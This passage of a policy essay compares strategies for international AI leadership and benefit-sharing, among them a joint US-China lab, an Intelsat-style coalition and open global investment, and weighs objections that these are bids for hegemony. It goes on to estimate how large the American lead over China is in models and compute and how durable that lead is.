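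The disagreement is smaller than it may sound. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version that bans new data centres. According to a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, that version would also be easier to enforce. Forethought isn't sure which version is safer either, but argues for starting with the limits on compute because governments can easily relax them later. Starting without them would mean asking people to destroy enormously valuable data centres if the plan went wrong. This is a good argument unless the main danger is a hidden project, which would gain more from better algorithms than from the legal projects' extra chips.

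### A laboratory that both rivals own

Plan A leaves American and Chinese companies separate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging two of the best, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single lab backed by both governments.

They think AI disarmament is a "nonstarter" because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose the cures and economic growth that the same systems would have brought, whereas a country that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on hospitals. But an AI model, unlike a missile, is computer code, and copying it costs almost nothing. If the United States built the best model in the world and gave China a copy, China would catch up immediately and the race would be over.

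The United States or China could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret, so neither could be sure it had received the other's best. Goldstein and Salib propose solving this by making the joint laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would hire the top researchers from each country. It would train one base model and then adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

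They also want the two countries to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Two countries with the same model aren't equal if one can run far more copies of it. If the United States had 800,000 chips and China had 80,000, and each chip ran one copy, the United States would have ten times as many AI researchers, hackers or military planners as China. To even this out, it would have to give China the use of 360,000 chips. Unlike the model, chips are expensive and can't be copied.

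This makes the joint laboratory one of the most generous forms of power-sharing yet proposed. It also partly solves the commitment problem, because once China has a model's weights, the United States can't take them back. But the two countries would have to trust each other again with each new model. Either could take the joint model home and improve it in secret. Goldstein and Salib argue that both sides will be secure as long as the laboratory stays at the frontier, but they don't explain how either side could check that it was still there. The laboratory would probably need inspections much like Plan A's.

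They write that the only downside of making peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world". But the United States would also lose the ordinary military and economic advantages it has now. The joint laboratory would also concentrate advanced AI in the hands of two governments, while Plan A spreads it among many companies and countries. In one of Kokotajlo's war games, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. A joint laboratory might reduce the risk of war between the two countries but make that kind of outcome easier to bring about.

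### Intelsat for AGI

Building with allies is politically easier than building with China. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought propose an international AGI project based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States was far ahead in satellites and could probably have built a system alone. Instead, it invited other countries to own one jointly. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the American member, the company Comsat, 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so the United States could block them but couldn't make them alone. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes. The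 Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival system.

MacAskill and Hadshar think this is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because AGI will mostly have commercial uses, as satellites did. In a fuller design from January 2026, the United States would found the project with close allies, including countries essential to the chip industry, and would have the largest share of the weighted votes. Countries outside the project would get some of its benefits, along with assurances that members wouldn't use AGI to violate their sovereignty.

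Intelsat for AGI would give the allies power from the start, as members of a joint project, so they wouldn't have to rely on an American promise to share later. But China would have to decide whether to believe the members' assurances, much as it would under Amodei's coalition. Allied votes might make those assurances a little more credible, because breaking them could require the consent of several governments.

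The allies' protection depends on which decisions the United States can make alone. Allies with 40% of the votes could block a cut-off like the one that hit Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 if the rules required a two-thirds majority, but not if a simple majority were enough. Washington would have to accept a two-thirds rule while it was ahead, and give up the freedom to act quickly in an emergency.

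Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, suggests something closer to how AI companies already work. In his 2025 open global investment model, private companies build AGI under rules that their host government sets, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. A Chinese pension fund, for example, could own part of an American AI company and profit if that company won the race. This needs much less diplomacy than a joint project and gives foreigners a stake before anyone knows how valuable it will be. But it protects them less, because shareholders can vote on company business but can't stop the host government from taxing away the profits, seizing the company or using its AI for war. The gains would also go mainly to people who already had money to invest.

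These designs differ most in when sharing begins and whether China is a partner or an outsider.

| Design | Who leads | Who shares power or ownership | When sharing starts | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-then-share, as Aschenbrenner describes it | The United States and its allies | The leaders keep control | Once the leaders are clearly winning | Peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, if they accept limits |
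| Plan A | The United States at first, then companies in many countries | The United States and China set the limits together | When the deal begins, before superintelligence | Access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth, but little say |
| Joint US-China laboratory | The laboratory itself | The United States and China, roughly equally | From the start | Nothing specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | A US-led coalition | Member governments, through weighted votes | From the start for members | Some benefits and assurances about their sovereignty |
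| Open global investment | One or more private companies | Shareholders from any country, under the host government's rules | As soon as investors can buy shares | A chance to buy shares |

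## The objection that the strategy is a bid for hegemony

Critics call a lead-then-share strategy a bid for hegemony because the leaders, unlike the members of a joint project, decide what to share when they are already ahead.

Hegemony here means that one actor sets the rules and others accept them because they have no choice. A lead alone doesn't amount to that. If American models were a year ahead but India could reject American terms and manage well enough with other models, the United States would not be a hegemon. Chinese officials use the word as a serious accusation. The preamble to China's constitution lists hegemonism with imperialism and colonialism among the things the country opposes.

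The objection combines three charges: that a rival's consent means little if it had no real alternative, that benefits the leader can withdraw keep the recipients subordinate, and that talk of democracy and sharing is a pretext for American or corporate power. One charge can apply to a plan when another doesn't. If the United States gave a beaten China a large, irrevocable gift, China wouldn't be dependent, but it would still have accepted the settlement under pressure.

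### Consent under pressure

Aschenbrenner's deal and Amodei's 2024 plan both rely on leaving China with no better option than to accept. Amodei's coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off taking "the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American chip controls, quotes this line and predicts that its supporters will be unpleasantly surprised by how great powers behave.

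There is also a moral objection that applies if the pressure succeeds. Suppose China values its prospects in AI at 60 under free trade. Chip controls and lost markets reduce this to 30, and the United States then offers a deal worth 40. China accepts because 40 is better than 30, although it is 20 worse off than before the pressure began. Its acceptance shows only that the deal is better than the alternative, which the United States made worse.

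An American official could reply that nobody owes China advanced chips. On that view, the fair starting point is 30 and the deal is a gain of 10. International law similarly treats economic pressure differently from force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Some developing countries wanted it to cover economic pressure, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it. So China would have a weak legal complaint about a treaty it signed to get chips, but a much stronger one if it signed for fear of attack.

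Amodei's coalition would apply pressure through both military superiority and the benefits of AI. In a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he calls the first "the stick" and the second "the carrot". The leading country in Aschenbrenner's scenario might be able to disable China's nuclear weapons, so any offer it made would carry a threat even if nobody mentioned it.

Terms that a country accepts under pressure can still be good. West Germany and Japan had little say in the order that followed the Second World War, and both prospered in it. But people judge that order by its contents and results, since a defeated country's agreement is weak evidence of fairness. Advocates of lead-then-share therefore can't rely on China's eventual agreement to show that the terms are fair. They have to defend the terms themselves, which is difficult while the terms are so vague.

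It is also unclear whose consent matters. The Chinese government would treat Amodei's plan to get round its censorship as an attack, but many Chinese citizens might welcome it, so the government's refusal wouldn't settle what they want. But a US-led coalition would also set rules for Indonesians and Brazilians, who can't vote for the American president.

### Benefits that the leader can switch off

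The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed how quickly a leader can withdraw access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June without specific details of the government's concern. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch the models off for everyone to comply.

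The order treated allies like rivals. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy among the countries the order covered, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, responded three days later in *Dependence Day?* (2026), which concluded that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and that Europe needed its own computing power and frontier research.

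Washington did have a safety reason. It believed someone had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, although Anthropic considered the flaw minor. A government that discovers a truly dangerous flaw in a model should be able to stop people using it, and a model that nobody can withdraw is riskier for everyone. Since access should be revocable, the complaint about dependence has to be about who decides to revoke it, on what evidence, and whether the countries that lose access have any say.

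Countries can also become more dependent on a supplier that never cuts off their access. In the past, countries that imported foreign technology could learn from it, start their own firms and move on to more valuable work, as China did. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that AI, by contrast, offers developing countries only leased access to someone else's platform. Once a country has built AI into its power grid or hospitals, replacing it is expensive, so the supplier can raise prices or attach conditions.

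American officials have sometimes described this as the aim. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States would sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the chips. Phenomenal World notes that China could refuse because it has a strong technology sector, which most countries don't.

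In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that international sharing schemes have rarely reduced inequalities of power. For example, poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually haven't received the resulting products on fair terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit-sharing to follow the same pattern, partly because the United States could use it to strengthen its position against China.

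A country with no frontier developer has some choices. It can rent American models, which are usually the best, but Washington can cut off access. It can download Chinese open-weight models and keep its copies whatever Beijing does. But it would still depend on China for the next version, and Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas access. It can also build its own models, though few countries could afford to stay near the frontier.

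The remaining choice is to bargain with something the leader needs. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand both access to frontier models and help building its own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have leverage because the American lead in compute depends on their companies. In a precedent from medicine, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it feared foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Four years later, members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system under which companies that use such samples give something back, such as a share of their pandemic vaccines. A country with nothing comparable to withhold would have to take whatever the leader offered.

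### What the published plans promise

The charge of pretext is about motives. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that what Amodei calls an "entente" others privately call "hegemony" or "crush China". He doesn't identify these people, so this is weak evidence about Amodei's own motives. The commercial motive is easier to document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation.

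A company can profit from a policy that is also right, so the better test is what each plan commits the leader to do.

| Plan | Who sets the rules | What others would get | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) | The United States and its allies | Peaceful benefits and non-interference, for adversaries that accept limits | How much the leaders would share, and who could make them do it |
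| Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | A coalition of democracies | Benefits for countries that support the coalition | Which benefits, and who judges whether a country has earned them |
| The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) | The United States | American hardware and services, for countries that join its "AI alliance" | Whether anyone gets more than the right to buy |
| Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) | Democracies, with every frontier laboratory in the United States | American AI as customers | What China would receive for cooperating |
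| Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | The coalition's members | Chips, chipmaking equipment and mutual defence, for members | What stops Washington from overruling the arrangement |

Amodei's June plan is the hardest to dismiss as a pretext, because it would give allies things they could use to build their own AI. The White House plan offers exports but does not promise to share. President Trump has not adopted the sharing half of the strategy either. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

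The democracies in this strategy are also very unequal partners. Anthropic writes that responsibility for AI should rest with democratically elected governments. But in its preferred version of 2028, American AI is the backbone of the world economy and all the frontier laboratories are American, so only the US government would have direct authority over them. Anthropic also recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad so that Chinese companies can't gain a foothold. For a country that wants to keep its options open, this would create the dependence critics warn about.

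None of this proves bad faith, since a writer trying to persuade Washington may have good reason not to dwell on the rewards for Beijing. But Chinese officials read the same essays, and a plan that spells out the restrictions and leaves the rewards vague gives them little reason to think the rewards are real.

### Beijing's answer and its rival offer

Chinese responses to Anthropic's May essay focused on the company's commercial motives. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published by the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accuses Anthropic of trying to belittle its competitors, weaken them through government restrictions and win customers abroad. As evidence of anxiety, the article cites an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

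By July, China's commerce ministry had called proposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies a typical example of "AI hegemony", according to Caixin's *Business Brief (July 28)* (2026). Amodei's September essay called for the industry to slow down and for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

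Chinese researchers consulted by the state-run Global Times made more specific arguments. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI down will eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that if AI decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business but "strategic infrastructure". This implies that the more Anthropic stresses the strategic importance of AI, the more reason foreign governments have to see the company as an arm of the American state.

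Chinese officials have a motive for making these accusations, since they want the chip controls lifted. They have also left room for talks. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, who told a defence conference that cooperation was increasingly needed and that the two countries should build up a dialogue. So Beijing's objection to American leadership doesn't rule out an agreement, though it probably rules out one that looks like submission.

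China also presents itself as the alternative. In July 2025 it published a non-binding action plan for global AI governance, which emphasises national sovereignty, a central role for the United Nations and help for developing countries. It also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the organization, which is headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States did not sign.

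This is competition for influence as well as an offer of help. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and "diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A country that worries about American lock-in has reason to worry about this too.

Governments outside both camps seem more concerned about their own independence than about which power leads. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) report in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that the June cut-off served as a warning in both India and Europe about relying on foreign suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij find that poorer countries mainly want control over AI for their own development, and that the American-Chinese rivalry makes it harder for them to choose suppliers freely. According to Phenomenal World, the choice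 between American and Chinese infrastructure may matter little to many of these countries, because the benefits often fail to arrive. Brazil's push to adopt AI, for example, has done little so far for jobs or productivity.

A lead-then-share plan that promised only better AI would leave out much of what these governments want. They may prefer a somewhat weaker model they control to a stronger one they rent.

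### If somebody has to lead

Defenders of the strategy often reply that somebody will lead anyway. Only the United States and China have laboratories near the frontier, and Di's essay suggests that at least some influential people in China would use an advantage much as American strategists would. If the United States held back, countries wouldn't necessarily end up as equals. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to leadership as such, but it doesn't justify a particular size or use of a lead. The United States led Intelsat, for example, without being able to make the important decisions alone.

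Another reply is that an authoritarian state leading in AI would be worse. Anthropic's strongest evidence is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. In the past, a dictator needed many people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people could refuse. AI could remove that check. China has also sold surveillance technology to other autocracies. If the only choice were between American and Chinese dominance, these facts would be a strong reason to prefer American dominance.

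But Anthropic's two scenarios don't offer that choice. In the one it fears, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, and the danger is that China deploys them faster and sells them more widely. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the step from a close race to "authoritarian AI leadership". A close race may be dangerous for other reasons, but neither country would be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

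Democracy also protects a country's own citizens much better than it protects foreigners. American voters can remove a president who abuses AI at home, but a Kenyan hospital that loses access to an American model has no such remedy. For Kenya, the comparison depends largely on how each power treats outsiders, and the June order somewhat weakened the American case. The French AI and Digital Council argues in its longer note, *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, that Washington's approach closely resembles China's because the state asserts control over the technology in both countries.

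The most hopeful reply is that countries will accept a hegemon that provides public goods, which benefit everyone and exclude no one. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country was willing and able to stabilise the world economy. After 1945 the United States took on much of that role, and most of Western Europe wanted it to.

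AI can provide public goods of this kind. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security flaws in one month than they fixed in all of 2025. Anyone in China or Kenya who updates the browser is safer as a result, and the American government can't take the repairs back. But Anthropic or the American government can deny anyone access to Mythos itself. Most of the benefits in lead-then-share plans are more like access to Mythos than like the repairs to Firefox.

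The post-war record also shows how important it is that countries can say no to a leader. In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. France could accept American leadership partly because it could refuse parts of it. In 1954, by contrast, the United States helped overthrow the elected government of Guatemala. So the reply shows that countries can live happily with a very powerful leader, but its best examples are cases where the leader's power had limits. How a dominant AI power could limit its own power in this way is a separate, harder problem.

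### Telling an offer from a pretext

A leader that meant to keep everything could easily give speeches about shared prosperity or found an alliance, so these are weak evidence that it intends to share. Actions that such a leader would be reluctant to take are more useful evidence.

One way to answer the objection is to name a stopping point. A government that wants a settlement can say how far ahead is enough and what China would have to do for the chip controls to end. Anthropic names a target, but in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing at that point. The stopping point can also move when forecasts change. ChinAI notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the May 2026 essay forecasts it by 2028. A slip of a year or two is normal for a forecast, but a leader who promises to share "once it matters" can use each slip as a reason to wait.

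Another sign is whether sharing starts while the leader still needs something in return. The United States could already give Chinese hospitals or software companies a small, fixed benefit and see whether both sides kept to the terms. If every benefit comes only after the leader has won, nobody can check whether the leader keeps its promise until it is too late to respond.

The rules for cutting countries off would also indicate the leader's intentions. A serious offer would require notice and published reasons, and would let someone other than the leader hear appeals. It would allow emergency suspensions for a short, fixed period, since some flaws can't wait for a hearing. The June order provided none of these protections. A leader that wanted common safety rules rather than control would also let foreign inspectors into its own data centres instead of only inspecting other countries'.

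The clearest evidence on whether the strategy is a bid for hegemony might be how Washington treats a friendly country that refuses to choose sides. Suppose Brazil bought American AI, joined China's new organisation and rejected one of Washington's conditions. If Washington kept supplying Brazil on the agreed terms, the charge of hegemony would look much weaker. If it stopped, Chinese officials could reasonably expect it to treat China even worse.

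## How large a lead must be and how long it lasts

How much a leading country could demand of others depends on how far ahead it is. People who want the United States to lead differ widely on how large the lead should be, partly because they want it for different purposes. A pause for safety work needs the smallest lead. Persuading a rival to accept a deal usually needs a larger one, and forcing a nuclear-armed state to obey needs one so large that it may never exist.

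### Enough to pause, to bargain or to compel

To pause, the leader only has to stay ahead until it finishes its safety work. If the work takes four months and the rival keeps to its usual pace, a five-month lead is enough. The rival doesn't have to agree to anything or even know about the pause. But nobody knows how long the work would take. People use "pausing for safety" to mean both testing one new model, which might take a month, and learning to control superintelligence, which might take years.

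A deal requires a larger lead, because the rival has to believe that it probably can't catch up. A country five months behind can still hope to catch up during the leader's pause or during negotiations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching up is worth 100 to China, staying behind is worth 10, and the American offer is worth 40. If China has an even chance of catching up, competing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so China rejects the offer. It accepts only if its chance of catching up is below one in three.

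The United States could also improve the offer. If it were worth 70, China would accept with any chance below two in three. The more generous the offer, the smaller the lead needed, so a target such as Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is hard to judge without some idea of what the leader would offer. The example ignores the cost of competing and the risk of a catastrophe, both of which would make China more willing to settle.

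A pause sometimes needs at least as large a lead as a deal does. If alignment took five years, no plausible lead would last that long, and a deal that slowed both sides would be the easier way to get the time.

A leader needs a decisive strategic advantage to compel a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear powers keep secure retaliatory forces to stop anyone from getting one. These weapons, such as missiles on submarines or mobile trucks, would survive a first strike and could hit back. Suppose the target has 600 warheads. An attack that disables 95% of them leaves 30, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. To expect fewer than one surviving warhead, the attacker must disable more than 99.8%, and it can't rehearse against the real target.

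Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks this would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by keeping them off every outside network. Delaney also considers swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks dozens of warheads might still get through. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader could still suffer heavy losses, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would win almost unharmed. A president who expected to win but lose several cities might never carry out the threat, and China would know that.

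Aschenbrenner is more confident, but the leader would have to design and build weapons and defences within the one to three years he describes, and manufacturing is slower than software development. Meanwhile, its rival could build more warheads or prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack.

A secure nuclear deterrent could prevent even a country that is years ahead in AI from compelling its rivals, but it raises the lead needed for a deal much less. China wouldn't start a nuclear war over losing export markets to American companies, so it could feel strong pressure to settle even while all its missiles still worked.

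### The lead in late 2026

The easiest gap to measure is the one between closed American models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and outsiders can test them freely. The strongest on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months.

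The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model came out. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95 days. The gap at release seems to be shrinking, although three releases are too few to be sure.

Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That is at the short end of the range Amodei gave in May, when he said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber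 abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Some of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4–6 months behind when the questions were public, but 8–10 months behind when they were private. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

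A model can also do serious harm while well behind the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security repairs that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A seven-month American lead in cybersecurity doesn't make American browsers safe from such a model.

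The gap in chips is far larger than the gap in models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it can supply to chips, and from that how many chips it holds. They estimate that its compute equals that of 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

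Production is just as lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's best, so Nvidia's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. This matches Anthropic's figure for 2026, which puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's. The analysis Anthropic relies on projects that Huawei will fall to 2% in 2027, while Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

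But Huawei doesn't supply all of China's compute, since Chinese companies also buy, smuggle or rent American chips. According to Epoch AI's data on chip imports, summarised by Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap is smallest in electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. Only some of those data centres hold AI chips, so China's figure is a better guide to how fast it could expand if it got the chips than to how much AI compute it has now. The figure is also uncertain, because published estimates differ 15-fold.

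| What people measure | American lead | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Compute at Colossus 2 and at Horinger | 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute that Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026 | 25 times | Somala and Bye |
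| AI compute that has reached each country since 2022 | 7 times | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Power capacity of all data centres | About 2 times | Everlyn and colleagues |

A lead of three to seven months would cover a short pause. It probably isn't enough to make China stop trying to catch up, since Chinese companies have stayed about this far behind for two years, and it is far too short to compel China.

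### Why so many more chips buy only a few months

One reason is that training a model takes only a small part of a country's chips. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Horinger has only a fourteenth of Colossus 2's compute, but if its chips ran at 40% of their full speed, the whole site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

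Extra compute also speeds up research less than proportionally. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour is the work of human or AI researchers, and compute is the chips they run experiments on. By this formula, a Chinese company with as many good researchers as an American one but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% (0.1^0.45) of the American company's speed. The formula is only a rough model, but it shows why talent can make up for many missing chips.

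The follower also has an easier job. It knows from the leader's products what is possible and roughly how long it takes, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader.

The chip shortage constrains Chinese companies more when they serve customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. The United States can therefore run many more copies of its models than China can, even when the models are close in capability. If those copies start to do most AI research, the advantage in chips could become a larger advantage in models.

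### How automated research could widen the lead

Delaney notes that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates its research. Chips would then matter more, as Greenblatt's formula shows. While people do the research, China can match American labour and is slowed only by running fewer experiments. Once AIs do the research, the amount of labour also depends on chips. If both countries had equally good AI researchers and China had a tenth of the chips, it would have a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the experiments, and its progress would drop from 35% of the American speed to 10%.

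The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their estimate is 1.4 times when they include models from every developer.

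METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, while Tadepalli puts its share below half. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test their extra ideas, so much of the speed-up should be credited to those chips. The dispute makes only a limited difference to a lead-then-share strategy, because a rival short of chips would struggle to copy the speed-up in either case. It would need chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas.

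Even so, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier, measured in months, hasn't grown while Anthropic has been speeding up. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been a few months earlier. A follower can only stay the same number of months behind an accelerating leader by accelerating too. Chinese companies may be automating their own research or copying more. The gap in ability may still be growing, because if the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month gap now represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before.

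### How the lead leaks away

Distillation may be the cheapest way to catch up. Anthropic says that Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts and collect its models' answers in bulk. A former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has called distillation a shortcut that saves companies from building their own training data.

Better data seems to have contributed more to AI progress than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. If the same is true of large models, someone who copies the leader's data gets most of the benefit of the leader's advances without knowing how the leader built its model.

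American companies could make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, or by keeping their best models for internal use. Keeping models internal would protect more of the lead, but it would deprive allies and customers of the benefits the lead is supposed to provide. Compute also limits distillation, since a company still needs a fair amount of it to train on the answers it collects.

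Smuggling chips and renting them abroad narrow the gap in chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Renting may be harder to stop because it is legal.

China could erase the lead in models overnight by stealing the weights of the best American one. It would still have far fewer chips to run the model on, and Delaney notes that this might keep China from being competitive even with the same models. But China could also use the stolen model to do AI research as well as the United States could, at the point when the United States was relying on its own model's research to pull ahead.

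Companies can legally give away a model by releasing its weights, but American companies now leak little to China like this. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open weights have a bigger effect on other countries, since any country with enough chips can now run a model about three months behind the best. Krywko points out that Moonshot also gains, because other organisations supply the computing power it lacks.

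Publication works more slowly. The methods and data in Patel and Han's experiment were all public. Multiplying their two figures (12 × 3.7) gives about a 44-fold saving in compute over six years, which anyone could have had without theft. Companies now keep more of their research secret, so publication may contribute less in future, but their engineers still change jobs and talk to each other.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to models' recent gains in ability. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had written that most gains had historically come from using more compute. Each claim could be true of a different period, but they suggest different policies. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but an engineer can memorize an algorithm and take it abroad. If algorithms now matter most, export controls on chips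 protect the part of the lead that contributes less directly, and Aschenbrenner was right to worry so much about spies.

Kaplan's point is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a lead would last, with two qualifications. First, he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, which produces the algorithms. Second, some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times bigger 4 times as efficient. A follower that stole it would gain less than the leader if it could only do smaller runs. Horinger's size suggests that Chinese companies can already do quite large ones.

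### The arithmetic of spending a lead

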